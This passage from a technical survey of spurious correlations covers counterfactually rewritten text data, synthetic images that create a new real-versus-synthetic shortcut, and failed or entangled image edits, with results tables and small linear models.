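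Yang and colleagues also used masked images in SENTINEL's training in another way, making the full photograph's description less likely when the model sees the masked version. The rate on the standard test fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy on general questions about pictures fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. Most of the description is still true of the masked image, so this training also discourages true statements and can make the model too cautious.

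A test that uses only removed objects would reward a model for always answering "no". *DO-Bench* (2026) therefore asks about two objects in each scene, one typical of the scene but removed and one unusual there but present. *CFCamo* (2026) applies object removal to training for camouflaged object detection, where a model has to find a hidden animal or abstain if there is none.

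## What counterfactually edited text has shown

Text classifiers also rely on spurious features. A classifier trained on film reviews may treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, although both words describe genre, not opinion. One remedy is to have people rewrite each review just enough to reverse its verdict. A negative review of a horror film then becomes a positive one, and "horror" no longer indicates the label. Researchers have tested this repeatedly and disagree about how much it helps.

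### Rewriting film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDb film reviews so that each gave the opposite verdict. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8. Others added quotation marks to make praise sound sarcastic. Each rewrite took about five minutes. When two workers rewrote the same review, their edits overlapped by only about a quarter, so there were usually many ways to reverse a verdict.

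The table gives accuracy on original and rewritten test reviews for a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, rewritten | BERT, originals | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
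| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on rewritten ones, and training on rewritten reviews also failed on originals. Rewriting reverses the spurious link: horror reviews are mostly negative in the original set and mostly positive in the rewritten one. Training on both sets cancels the link, much as opposite-background copies do for birds. It lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than two points compared with training on the same number of originals. BERT relied less on the spurious words to begin with, perhaps because it had already been trained on so much other text.

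Training on both sets also made BERT more accurate on text from other sources. Its accuracy on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews was 3.6 to 5.1 percentage points higher than after training on 3,400 original reviews.

### A linear model of the benefit

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a simple causal model. Let $x_1$ be the wording that expresses an opinion, $x_2$ the wording that reveals the genre, and $z$ a hidden common cause of both:

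$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = a x_1 + u_y.$$

The $u$ terms are independent noise. A linear model given the exact value of $x_1$ puts no weight on $x_2$, because genre adds no information once the opinion is known. If the model is given only a noisy version of $x_1$, genre helps predict the opinion. With $a = b = c = 1$ and all variances equal to 1, including the added noise's, the weights are 0.6 for opinion and 0.2 for genre. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a network learns from limited data act like this noise. Rewriting pairs each genre with both opinions, which removes the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and returns the weight on genre to zero.

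If this is right, the words that workers changed should matter most on reviews from other sites. To test this, the researchers replaced either those words or all the others in the training reviews with random words, then measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Words replaced | Linear, IMDb | Linear, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the workers edited | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
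| All others | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier's results fit the prediction well. Scrambling the unedited words lowered its accuracy on IMDb but slightly raised it on Yelp. For BERT, the same scrambling lowered accuracy on both, though the drop on Yelp was less than half the drop from scrambling the edited words. The pattern disappeared when automatic methods chose the important words.

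They also repeated the comparison with training sets of equal size, using four classifiers and test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Human rewrites beat the same number of ordinary reviews in all 12 comparisons, while rewrites from four automatic methods of the time did so in only 8 of 48.

### The same test on sentence pairs

The evidence is less favourable for natural language inference, the task of classifying whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SNLI, a standard collection of about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, the workers who wrote the hypotheses often produced contradictions by adding words such as "nobody", so a classifier given only the hypothesis can still get 69% right.

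Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had workers rewrite either the premise or the hypothesis of each pair to fit each of the other two labels. Four rewrites per original turned about 1,670 pairs into 8,300. BERT's accuracy was as follows:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 1,670 originals and their rewrites (8,300) | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
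| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of equal size, using the rewrites raised scores by 20 points on pairs with rewritten premises, where the same hypothesis appears with different labels and so can't predict the label alone. It lowered scores by 4.3 points on original pairs. All the gains in this table are on pairs rewritten by the same procedure as the training data.

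In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same 8,300 pairs and, separately, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested the models on MNLI, an unedited collection of sentence pairs from more varied sources. Models trained on the originals and rewrites together did better than those trained on the 1,670 originals alone, but no better than those trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

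The rewrites may even have strengthened one spurious link. Huang and colleagues also tested the models on an existing set of difficult pairs, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but the model trained with rewrites did worse on these pairs than either of the other models. A minimal edit also repeats most of the original text. The set with rewrites contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample.

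These results are consistent with the ones on film reviews. A long review contains many words that are irrelevant to its verdict, and rewriting the review breaks their correlation with the label all at once. A sentence pair is short, and nearly any of its words can decide the label.

### Edits teach only the features they change

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how rewriting can do harm. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman's two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, each number appears equally often with both labels. A model trained on these edits then learns to ignore the number, just as it would learn to ignore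 a film's genre.

A small version of their linear model shows the cost. Let the label be +1 or −1. The verb and the number are core features, each equal to 0.71 times the label plus noise with a variance of 1. A spurious feature equals the label plus the same amount of noise, which makes it as informative as the two core features together. An edited copy reverses the label and whichever core features the editor changes, and leaves everything else alone. The best linear classifier then has these accuracies:

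| Training data | Features used | Spurious link as in training | Link absent | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | All three | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Plus edits to both core features | Verb and number | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Plus edits to the verb only | Verb | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Editing only the verb removes the spurious feature but also removes the number feature. Training on the edited text beats unedited training when the link reverses, but only equals it when the link is absent. With a weaker verb feature (0.45) and a stronger number feature (0.89), accuracy after editing the verb falls to 67%, below the 76% for unedited training without the link.

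Joshi and He prove that partial edits can be worse than none, measuring error as the squared distance from the output of an ideal classifier. (They put the threshold at about 77% of the core signal, below which editing does harm. Their derivation leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features. Including it lowers the threshold to 50%, but the conclusion stands.)

They then sorted the human rewrites by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples:

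| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit gave better results than training on unedited data when the model was tested on that type, but worse results on the other types. The harm from training on insertions also appeared with other random samples of the data, but the drop from 74.9% to 68.6% did not. When edits made up a tenth of a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, insertions did no clear harm, presumably because the model could still learn the other features from the unedited pairs.

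Accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit, even with the total fixed at 1,400 examples. Adding more of the existing human rewrites was less useful. They helped more than ordinary SNLI pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, and the advantage also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with rewrites and 59.7% without, while the better-pretrained RoBERTa scored 70.0% with them and 73.8% without.

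Joshi and He also found, as Huang and colleagues had suspected, that an even larger share of the hypotheses with negation words were contradictions after rewriting than before. On MNLI pairs with such a word that are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### Letting a language model write the edits

If people edit too narrowly, a program might produce more varied edits. For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can request one of eight kinds of change, such as negation or a different quantity, and mark where it should go. People then only label the results. Labeling took about 36 seconds per usable sentence pair, compared with roughly two minutes for writing one. The generator also suggests changes that people tend to miss. For example, people asked to reverse "It is great for kids"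 think of "not great" more readily than "great for no one".

Wu and colleagues compared *Polyjuice* edits with the same number of additional ordinary examples. For sentiment, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.7% on one set of tweets and hardly changed on the original kind of review. For sentence pairs, MNLI accuracy was 86.0% with the edits and 86.1% without, although accuracy improved on some sets of deliberately difficult pairs. In a pilot, randomly chosen edits seemed no better than extra data for sentence pairs, so the researchers aimed the edits at particular patterns, such as prepositions. Using as many edits as original examples was also less effective than using a few.

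*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Its generator writes looser, more varied versions of a review, which in some settings were better training data than human rewrites.

Newer language models write far more fluent edits, but their effect on accuracy still depends on the generator and the test. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares four generators on the task of judging opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. All four raised accuracy on edited test pairs, the best from 62.8% to 74.6%. On ordinary test data, the same generator raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%, while two others lowered it slightly. In *Macro* (2026), which covers classification in several languages, only one of the generators tested improved accuracy on both datasets, and another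 reduced it on both.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for phrases that predict a label suspiciously well. "Nobody is", for example, occurred only in contradictions. A language model rewrote the premise to change the label but kept the hypothesis, so that each phrase appeared with conflicting labels. Further language-model queries checked the results, and each training pass mixed these pairs with a fresh sample of ordinary ones. The classifier got both the original and the rewrite right for 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, and its ordinary accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced the training and test rewrites, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier learning the style of the rewrites.

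### From text edits to background swaps

Most text edits change a core feature and the label. A background swap changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. Both can fill the same minority group, but they have opposite effects on whatever the editor leaves alone:

| | Edit that reverses the label | Edit that keeps the label |
|---|---|---|
| Feature the editor changes | Core | Spurious |
| Other core features | Lose their link with the label | Keep it |
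| Other spurious features | Lose their link with the label | Keep it |

Rewriting a review to reverse its label breaks the link between label and genre even if nobody has identified genre as a problem. However, the classifier also learns to ignore any core feature the editor did not change. Swapping the lake behind a duck for a forest avoids this risk because the bill, plumage and shape still go with the label, but it does not address spurious features that nobody has named, such as a second object beside the bird. Joshi and He's warning therefore applies most directly to image edits that turn one kind of bird into another, where the classifier may learn to ignore the bill if the generator changes only the plumage.

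Some recent text studies edit the spurious feature and keep the label. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to remove a suspected spurious feature from a text. One reviewer checked 100 edits that had passed an automatic filter and found that 94 kept the right label and 98 removed the feature. The mistakes were subtle changes of meaning, which are harder to notice than an error in an edited image, such as a bird's missing bill.

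Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make such edits when the classifier is in use, with no retraining. To predict a person's occupation from a biography, for instance, they produce a version for each gender and average the model's answers:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(x_s),$$

where $x_s$ is the text with the spurious feature set to $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. They prove that, with perfect edits and a model that has learned its training distribution exactly, any fixed weights rank texts in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the feature. The probabilities themselves may still be too high or too low. On two benchmarks and six language models, a version that chooses between fixed and estimated weights often came close to models fine-tuned on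 balanced data. The method needs an edit and a separate prediction for every value of the feature. An image classifier could average its answers over several backgrounds in the same way.

Studies of images can use the same controls as studies of text, though they edit different things. One is to compare edited data with an equal amount of other data. Text rewrites looked useful when compared with the 1,670 pairs they came from, but not when compared with 8,300 ordinary pairs. For images, a good control is an edit that adds variety without breaking the link between background and class, such as replacing a background with one from the same class. Same-class backgrounds accounted for about two-thirds of Nauen and colleagues' gain on ImageNet.

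Edits should also vary widely. Background edits should use many different scenes and, where several spurious features are likely, change each of them. Edits that change the object should alter every visible feature that distinguishes the classes.

Finally, classifiers should be tested on data that the editing procedure did not produce. In the sentence-pair studies, training on the same edited set instead of ordinary pairs raised scores by 20 points on rewritten premises but did not raise them on MNLI. A classifier trained on images with pasted birds therefore needs to be tested on unedited photographs of birds.

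## How synthetic images become a new shortcut

When developers generate images only for the rare groups, most images in those groups are synthetic. Generators leave traces that a network can detect, and by combining these with the background, the network may be able to predict the label without using the bird. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) identified this problem in *From Fake to Real* and proved that adding synthetic images can never fully remove it. Opposite-background copies and images with removed objects have a similar problem, because traces of editing could also help a network predict the label.

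### Counting the Waterbirds images

Suppose we use synthetic images to raise every group in the Waterbirds training set to 3,498 images, the size of the largest. This takes 3,314 landbirds on water, 3,442 waterbirds on land and 2,441 waterbirds on water. The background alone no longer predicts the label, because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. But the background and the source of the image together still do:

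| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, land | 3,498 | 56 | Landbird | 3,498 |
| Real, water | 184 | 1,057 | Waterbird | 1,057 |
| Synthetic, land | 0 | 3,442 | Waterbird | 3,442 |
| Synthetic, water | 3,314 | 2,441 | Landbird | 3,314 |

A rule that uses only these two facts is right on 11,311 of 13,992 training images, or 81%. On real photographs, it makes the same predictions as the old background rule, so it misclassifies every image in both minority groups.

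Another common design adds the same number of synthetic images to every group. If we spread the same 9,197 images evenly, a rule that uses only the background, without distinguishing real images from synthetic ones, is right on about 65% of the training set, so part of the original shortcut remains. A network that can distinguish them could also rely on the bird in synthetic images and on the background in real ones.

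### The theorem

Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the background and $G$ the source of the image, real or synthetic. Qraitem and colleagues assume that one class appears more often with background $b$ than with $b'$, and another more often with $b'$ than with $b$. They prove that, whatever synthetic images we add, the enlarged training set has

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y).$$

The proof takes two lines:

1. Adding synthetic images leaves the real ones unchanged, so among real images the background predicts the label exactly as well as before.
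2. If the label were independent of background and source together, it would also be independent of the background among the real images, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument applies whenever label and background are linked at all in the original data, so it covers more cases than the published condition. CelebA does not meet that condition, because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people, but the conclusion still holds.

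The theorem covers only adding images, not discarding or reweighting them. If we keep 56 real images from each Waterbirds group and add 3,442 synthetic ones to each, the label is independent of both background and source, but we discard 4,571 real images. Weighting the real images to balance their groups also works, but training then depends heavily again on the 56 real images of waterbirds on land.

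### What the theorem leaves open

The inequality doesn't show how strong the link is. With 100,000 synthetic images in every group, the background rule would be right on only 50.5% of the whole training set. It would still be right on 95% of the real images, but these would make up only about 1% of the set, so the network would gain little on average by treating real images differently.

The source in the theorem is also only an entry in the dataset's records, so the inequality would hold even if the generator were perfect and no network could recognise its images as synthetic. In that case, the inequality would be harmless.

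A network that can recognise synthetic images may not use that ability to predict the label. Diffusion Driven Balancing trains on both generated and real images, so the theorem applies to it, yet it does well on the worst group in Waterbirds, possibly because it repaints only the bird and keeps the rest of a real photograph.

Finally, the source cannot predict anything if every training image goes through the same processing. AutoBackSwap, for example, trains only on composites.

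### How easily networks recognise synthetic images

Classifiers can still easily tell images made by newer generators from real photographs. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) started with 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four recent generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0) made synthetic versions from the descriptions. A classifier then distinguished the real photographs from the synthetic versions almost perfectly, although the two sets had similar content and many of the synthetic images looked like photographs to people.

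*The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports close to 100% accuracy in separating real faces from those made by StyleGAN, a generator from 2019. Even after the known traces were removed, newly trained classifiers found other differences.

Odunlami and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to classify synthetic images correctly and real ones incorrectly. They trained it on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. It misclassified at most 0.5% of new synthetic images but 99.25% of new real ones. They stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. Among 90 different networks they trained only on correctly labelled synthetic images, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones.

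Filling the rare groups with synthetic images is an intermediate case between these two experiments. All the labels are correct, so the network can classify the images correctly using the bird. But a land background usually means "landbird" in a real image and always means "waterbird" in a synthetic one, which rewards the network for treating the two sources differently.

### Training on synthetic images first

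Qraitem and colleagues' remedy, also called From Fake to Real, never shows the network both sources in the same stage:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group, using prompts that name both the class and the spurious feature.
2. Train a network on these synthetic images alone.
3. Fine-tune it on the real photographs, by ordinary training or with a method such as GroupDRO.

All the images within each stage have the same source, so the source cannot help predict the label. But in the last stage the background predicts the label as strongly as ever, so the method depends on the network keeping enough of what it learned from the balanced images.

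They tested it on SpuCo Animals, which has four classes: small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds. Each class has a usual background, such as indoors for small dogs, in 95% to 99.9% of its training images. The table gives accuracy on real test images, averaged over four levels of bias:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
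| Synthetic images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, with equal numbers of synthetic images added to every group | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Mixed, with synthetic images filling up the rare groups | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Training on synthetic images first, then real ones, beat the better way of mixing them by 13 points. Keeping the two sources separate can't explain the gain alone, because the reverse order also separates them and its worst-group accuracy was no better than that of mixing. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that a network trained last on synthetic images fits them too closely. Ending on real photographs probably helps by itself, as it did when Nauen and colleagues trained on composites. A fairer comparison would be mixed training followed by a final round on real images.

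#### What the pretraining images contribute

CelebA-HQ is a set of high-quality celebrity portraits. Here the label is smiling and the spurious feature is gender.

| Synthetic images used for pretraining | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| Same bias as the real images | 69.6% |
| Prompts that do not mention gender | 77.6% |
| Balanced groups | 82.3% |

Balance matters, but almost half of the gain appeared even when the synthetic images repeated the original bias. That part must come from something else, such as the extra training images.

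In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, a version of their paper on Diffusion Driven Balancing, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) object that From Fake to Real is sensitive to prompts and requires knowledge of the spurious feature. Most of the gain remained when the prompts didn't mention gender, which partly answers the second objection. Faces may be a favourable case, though, because a generator asked for smiling people will produce both men and women, while one asked for waterbirds will mostly show them on water.

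#### Evidence that mixed training separates the sources

Qraitem and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features with t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together in two dimensions. After either kind of mixed training, real and synthetic images formed two separate clusters. After training on synthetic images first, the two groups lay much closer together. This suggests that mixed training leads a network to encode whether an image is real or synthetic, but it doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose a label.

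Accuracy on new synthetic images is more informative. The network trained with equal numbers of synthetic images in every group was 80.7% accurate on its worst synthetic group and 48.9% accurate on its worst real group. This is consistent with the network relying on the animal in synthetic images and on the background in real ones, although synthetic animals may just be easier to recognise.

When synthetic images filled the rare groups, the figures were 68.7% and 59.5%. If that network had learned the combined shortcut, it should do badly on synthetic images of the *common* groups, such as small dogs indoors. Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether those were the groups it got wrong.

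Another of their tests offers little support for the shortcut explanation. On UTKFace, they degraded the synthetic images with blur, noise and coarse pixels, which should make them easier to tell from real ones. If the shortcut were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen most with mixed training. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 7 points for both kinds of mixing and by 5.6 points for From Fake to Real, but this difference is far smaller than the variation between runs.

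### An independent comparison

Basu and colleagues also tried mixing their Clustered DreamBooth images with real ones, instead of using the two in separate stages. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| All real images plus balanced synthetic images | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| Real and synthetic images mixed so that all groups are equal | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
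| Synthetic images, then last layer refitted on real ones | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

On CelebA, mixing gave almost no benefit over real images alone, while training in two stages added more than 36 points. The third design had as many blond people as non-blond ones, so unequal class sizes cannot explain its failure. On Waterbirds, mixing helped considerably, so the synthetic images were useful there even if the network partly relied on their source.

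Basu and colleagues refit only the last layer because fine-tuning the whole network on biased photographs can bring the bias back. When they ran From Fake to Real, its worst-group accuracy was 69.5% on Waterbirds, 68.9% on CelebA and 67.4% on UTKFace, where using real images alone did better. On a version of CelebA in which only 0.1% of training images went against the usual correlation, From Fake to Real reached 22.8%, compared with 31.7% for ordinary training.

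They attribute this to the amount of tuning the method needs. Qraitem and colleagues' own settings support that explanation. In the fine-tuning stage, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, ranged from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-9}$. At the lowest rate, the parameters hardly move. A user would need suitable validation data to find the right value.

The last-layer refit that Luo and colleagues use also keeps the sources apart, because it involves only synthetic images.

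### Removing the difference between the sources

Some methods keep the mixture but try to stop the classifier from relying on the source. One option is to treat the source as a second spurious feature and apply GroupDRO or resampling to every combination of label, background and source. Qraitem and colleagues tried this, and it helped, but it doubles the number of groups. With the Waterbirds counts above, one of the eight groups (synthetic landbirds on land) would be empty, and the 56 real waterbirds on land would still be a separate group.

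Another option is to remove information about an image's source from the network's features. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) does this for networks that learn new classes in stages and no longer have photographs of the old ones. A generator supplies images of the old classes, so the training images are all synthetic for old classes and all real for new ones. The network then misclassifies real photographs of old classes as new classes. On a set of 100 classes learned in ten stages, replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the much newer Qwen-Image raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.3%.

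The remedy also generates images of the new classes, which gives the network both real and synthetic examples of the same thing. It subtracts the average feature vector of each source, then finds the main directions in which real and synthetic examples of a class still differ. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, each centred feature vector $z$ becomes

$$\tilde z = (I - \gamma\, U U^{\top})\, z,$$

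where $\gamma$ sets how much of each direction to remove. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and an extra loss term that pulls the two sources together, accuracy rose to 69.7%, close to the 70.5% from training on all the classes together. Removing the directions completely, with $\gamma = 1$, gave only 56.9%, which suggests that they also carry information about the classes. The same procedure could be applied to Waterbirds by generating images of the common groups too, but the experiments covered only learning in stages.

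A third option is to change the images themselves. File format, compression and image size can all reveal whether an image is synthetic, so real and synthetic images should at least match in these respects. Some researchers who build detectors of synthetic images go further and pass real photographs through a generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses an image and reconstructs it (*Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026). The reconstruction has the same content and size as the original but carries some of the generator's traces. Reconstructing every real training image this way would make the autoencoder's traces useless for predicting the label.

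Reconstructing the photographs with the autoencoder would not hide every difference. *DinoLizer* (2025) points out that an inpainted image has autoencoder traces throughout, but also has traces of the diffusion process in the repainted area. A reconstructed photograph has no diffusion traces, so a network could still use them to recognise the inpainted images. To match both kinds of trace, developers would have to repaint part of every training image, for example by giving each bird a new background, even if it is the same kind of background as before. The classifier would then never see an untouched photograph in training, and Nauen and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

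## Edits that change the wrong thing or target the wrong feature

Hiding the traces of editing does not help if the edits are wrong. An editor may leave the old background in place, damage the object or change a second feature along with the first. Even perfect edits can help less than expected if the classifier has another spurious feature to rely on, or if the background was useful evidence.

### When the old background or object survives

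In the earlier worked example, adding an opposite-background copy of every image lowers the agreement between background and label from 95% to 50%. If one edit in ten fails and leaves the old background, agreement among the copies is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, and agreement over the whole training set is (95% + 14%)/2 = 54.5%. The best classifier still follows the core feature, but it is 87% confident when the background agrees with that feature and 83% confident when it does not.

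Failure has a different effect when the edit is supposed to change the object and the label. If the old bird survives, the training set gains an unaltered photograph with the wrong label. The background still agrees with the label half the time, but the core feature becomes less reliable:

| Share of edits that fail | Editing the background: how often the background agrees with the label | Editing the object: how often the core feature agrees with the label |
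|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 85% |
| One in ten | 54.5% | 81.5% |
| Half | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| Three quarters | 83.8% | 58.8% |

With background edits, the core feature still predicts the label 85% of the time, so the background becomes the better predictor only when more than 78% of the edits fail. Failed object edits do more damage because they add mislabelled images to the groups they were meant to help.

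Failure rates can be high. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written editing instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. Five people judged each result, and a majority accepted only 230 of 720 edits to CelebA photographs and 144 of 632 edits to another set of faces.

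The table assumes that edits fail at random. If they fail mainly on tiny birds, whose core feature is hardest to see, the background may still agree with the label for nearly all of those birds, even when overall agreement is close to 50%.

### Dogs too small to repaint

Diffusion Driven Balancing, which repaints the object and changes the label, sometimes repainted the wrong thing on MetaShift. Its filter discarded 299 of the 400 images edited to turn dogs into cats. Yazdan Parast and colleagues explain that many of the original photographs showed a very small dog or none at all, so the segmentation model marked another animal or some other part of the picture, and the generator repainted that instead.

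| Edit | Attempted | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 400 | 75% |
| Cat to dog | 400 | 34% |
| Landbird to waterbird | 1,300 | 41% |
| Waterbird to landbird | 1,112 | 35% |
| Not blond to blond | 12,000 | 62% |
| Blond to not blond | 2,000 | 43% |

The paper gives 120,000 attempts for non-blond people in one place, but its breakdown by group adds up to 12,000. Many of the non-blond people were bald or wore hats, so there was little hair to recolour. In other portraits, the mask covered the face as well as the hair, and the generator drew a new face.

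Discarding bad images raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA. On MetaShift, where the filter removed the largest share of any class, accuracy rose only from 80.6% to 81.2%. Some of the discarded pictures may therefore have been harmless. For example, a photograph of a bench labelled "cat" still weakens the link between benches and dogs, even if no animal is visible.

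The filter's main weakness is that it relies on the biased classifier. It keeps an edited image only if the classifier's probability for the old class is low enough and the repainted area contributes enough to the score for the new class. A well-drawn waterbird in a forest can fail the first test because the forest still raises the probability of "landbird". The filter can also accept a bad edit. If the mask includes some of the background and the generator fills it with water, the water lowers the probability of "landbird" and adds to the repainted area's contribution to the "waterbird" score. The image can then pass both tests, and training on it strengthens the link between water and "waterbird" that the edit was meant to break.

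A separate object detector, like the one Yadav and colleagues use, avoids this dependence on the biased classifier. Human judges do too, but they are expensive. Jung and colleagues used people to check their test images but trained on unchecked edits from the same editor. Adding those edits made the classifier change its answer on fewer test pairs, 4.7% instead of 10.3%, so training can help even when many edits are poor.

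Better instructions to the generator also reduce the number of images discarded. On Waterbirds, without a learned token for each kind of bird, the filter discarded 1,018 images, and worst-group accuracy was 88.9%. With tokens learned from 10 to 40 examples, it discarded 737 to 818 images, and worst-group accuracy was 89.9% to 93.0%.

### Edits that change something else as well

An edit may change the chosen factor but also change others that a counterfactual image is supposed to hold fixed. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) calls this attribute entanglement and gives the example of an editor that adds glasses when asked to make someone older. According to the survey, attributes may be entangled because they are biologically related or only because they occur together in the generator's training data.

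*Learn Once, Edit Anywhere* (2024) measures entanglement by comparing CLIP's probabilities for several attributes before and after an edit. An edit to gender changed the gender score by 94.7 percentage points. It also lowered the beard score by 19.8 points, which is arguably part of the requested change, and the smile score by 4.3 points, which is not. In *NoiseCLR* (2023), making a person look like a child significantly changed the scores for "Indian" and "Asian", probably because of biases in Stable Diffusion.

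Edits to scenes can also change the wrong thing. *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2022) describes an editor that turned the sky and the ground gold when prompted for a golden church.

CLIP's scores are an imperfect measure because CLIP has learned associations of its own. For example, it might give a lower beard score to any face that looks female, whether or not the face has a beard. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate the attributes of generated faces, because a trained classifier's biases would have affected their method. They argue that a generator could change one attribute at a time only if its training data were unbiased, which is almost never practical. Their analysis uses the ratings to account for any other attributes that changed. *Benchmarking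 Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) also used human ratings, collecting nine per attribute for every image.

An easier check is to measure where the pixels changed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) did this for 480 pairs of images and found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were concentrated on the face. But if these are averages per pixel and the face fills less than about 13% of a picture, the changes outside it add up to more than those inside. The check also cannot detect unwanted changes within the face. In an example from *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), one editor added makeup to a man when asked to give him bangs.

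How much an extra change matters depends on the label. Jung and colleagues' editor tended to remove makeup when it made women look male, and they told their judges to accept this. Removing makeup does little harm if the label is hair colour, but if the label were "wearing lipstick", the edit would produce images of bare lips labelled "wearing lipstick".

Counterfactual edits are most needed when features in the training data are strongly correlated, which is also when entanglement is worst. Reddy and colleagues point out that counterfactual images become harder to generate as these correlations strengthen. They add loss terms that train their generator to distinguish the features it should change from those it should preserve.

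### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

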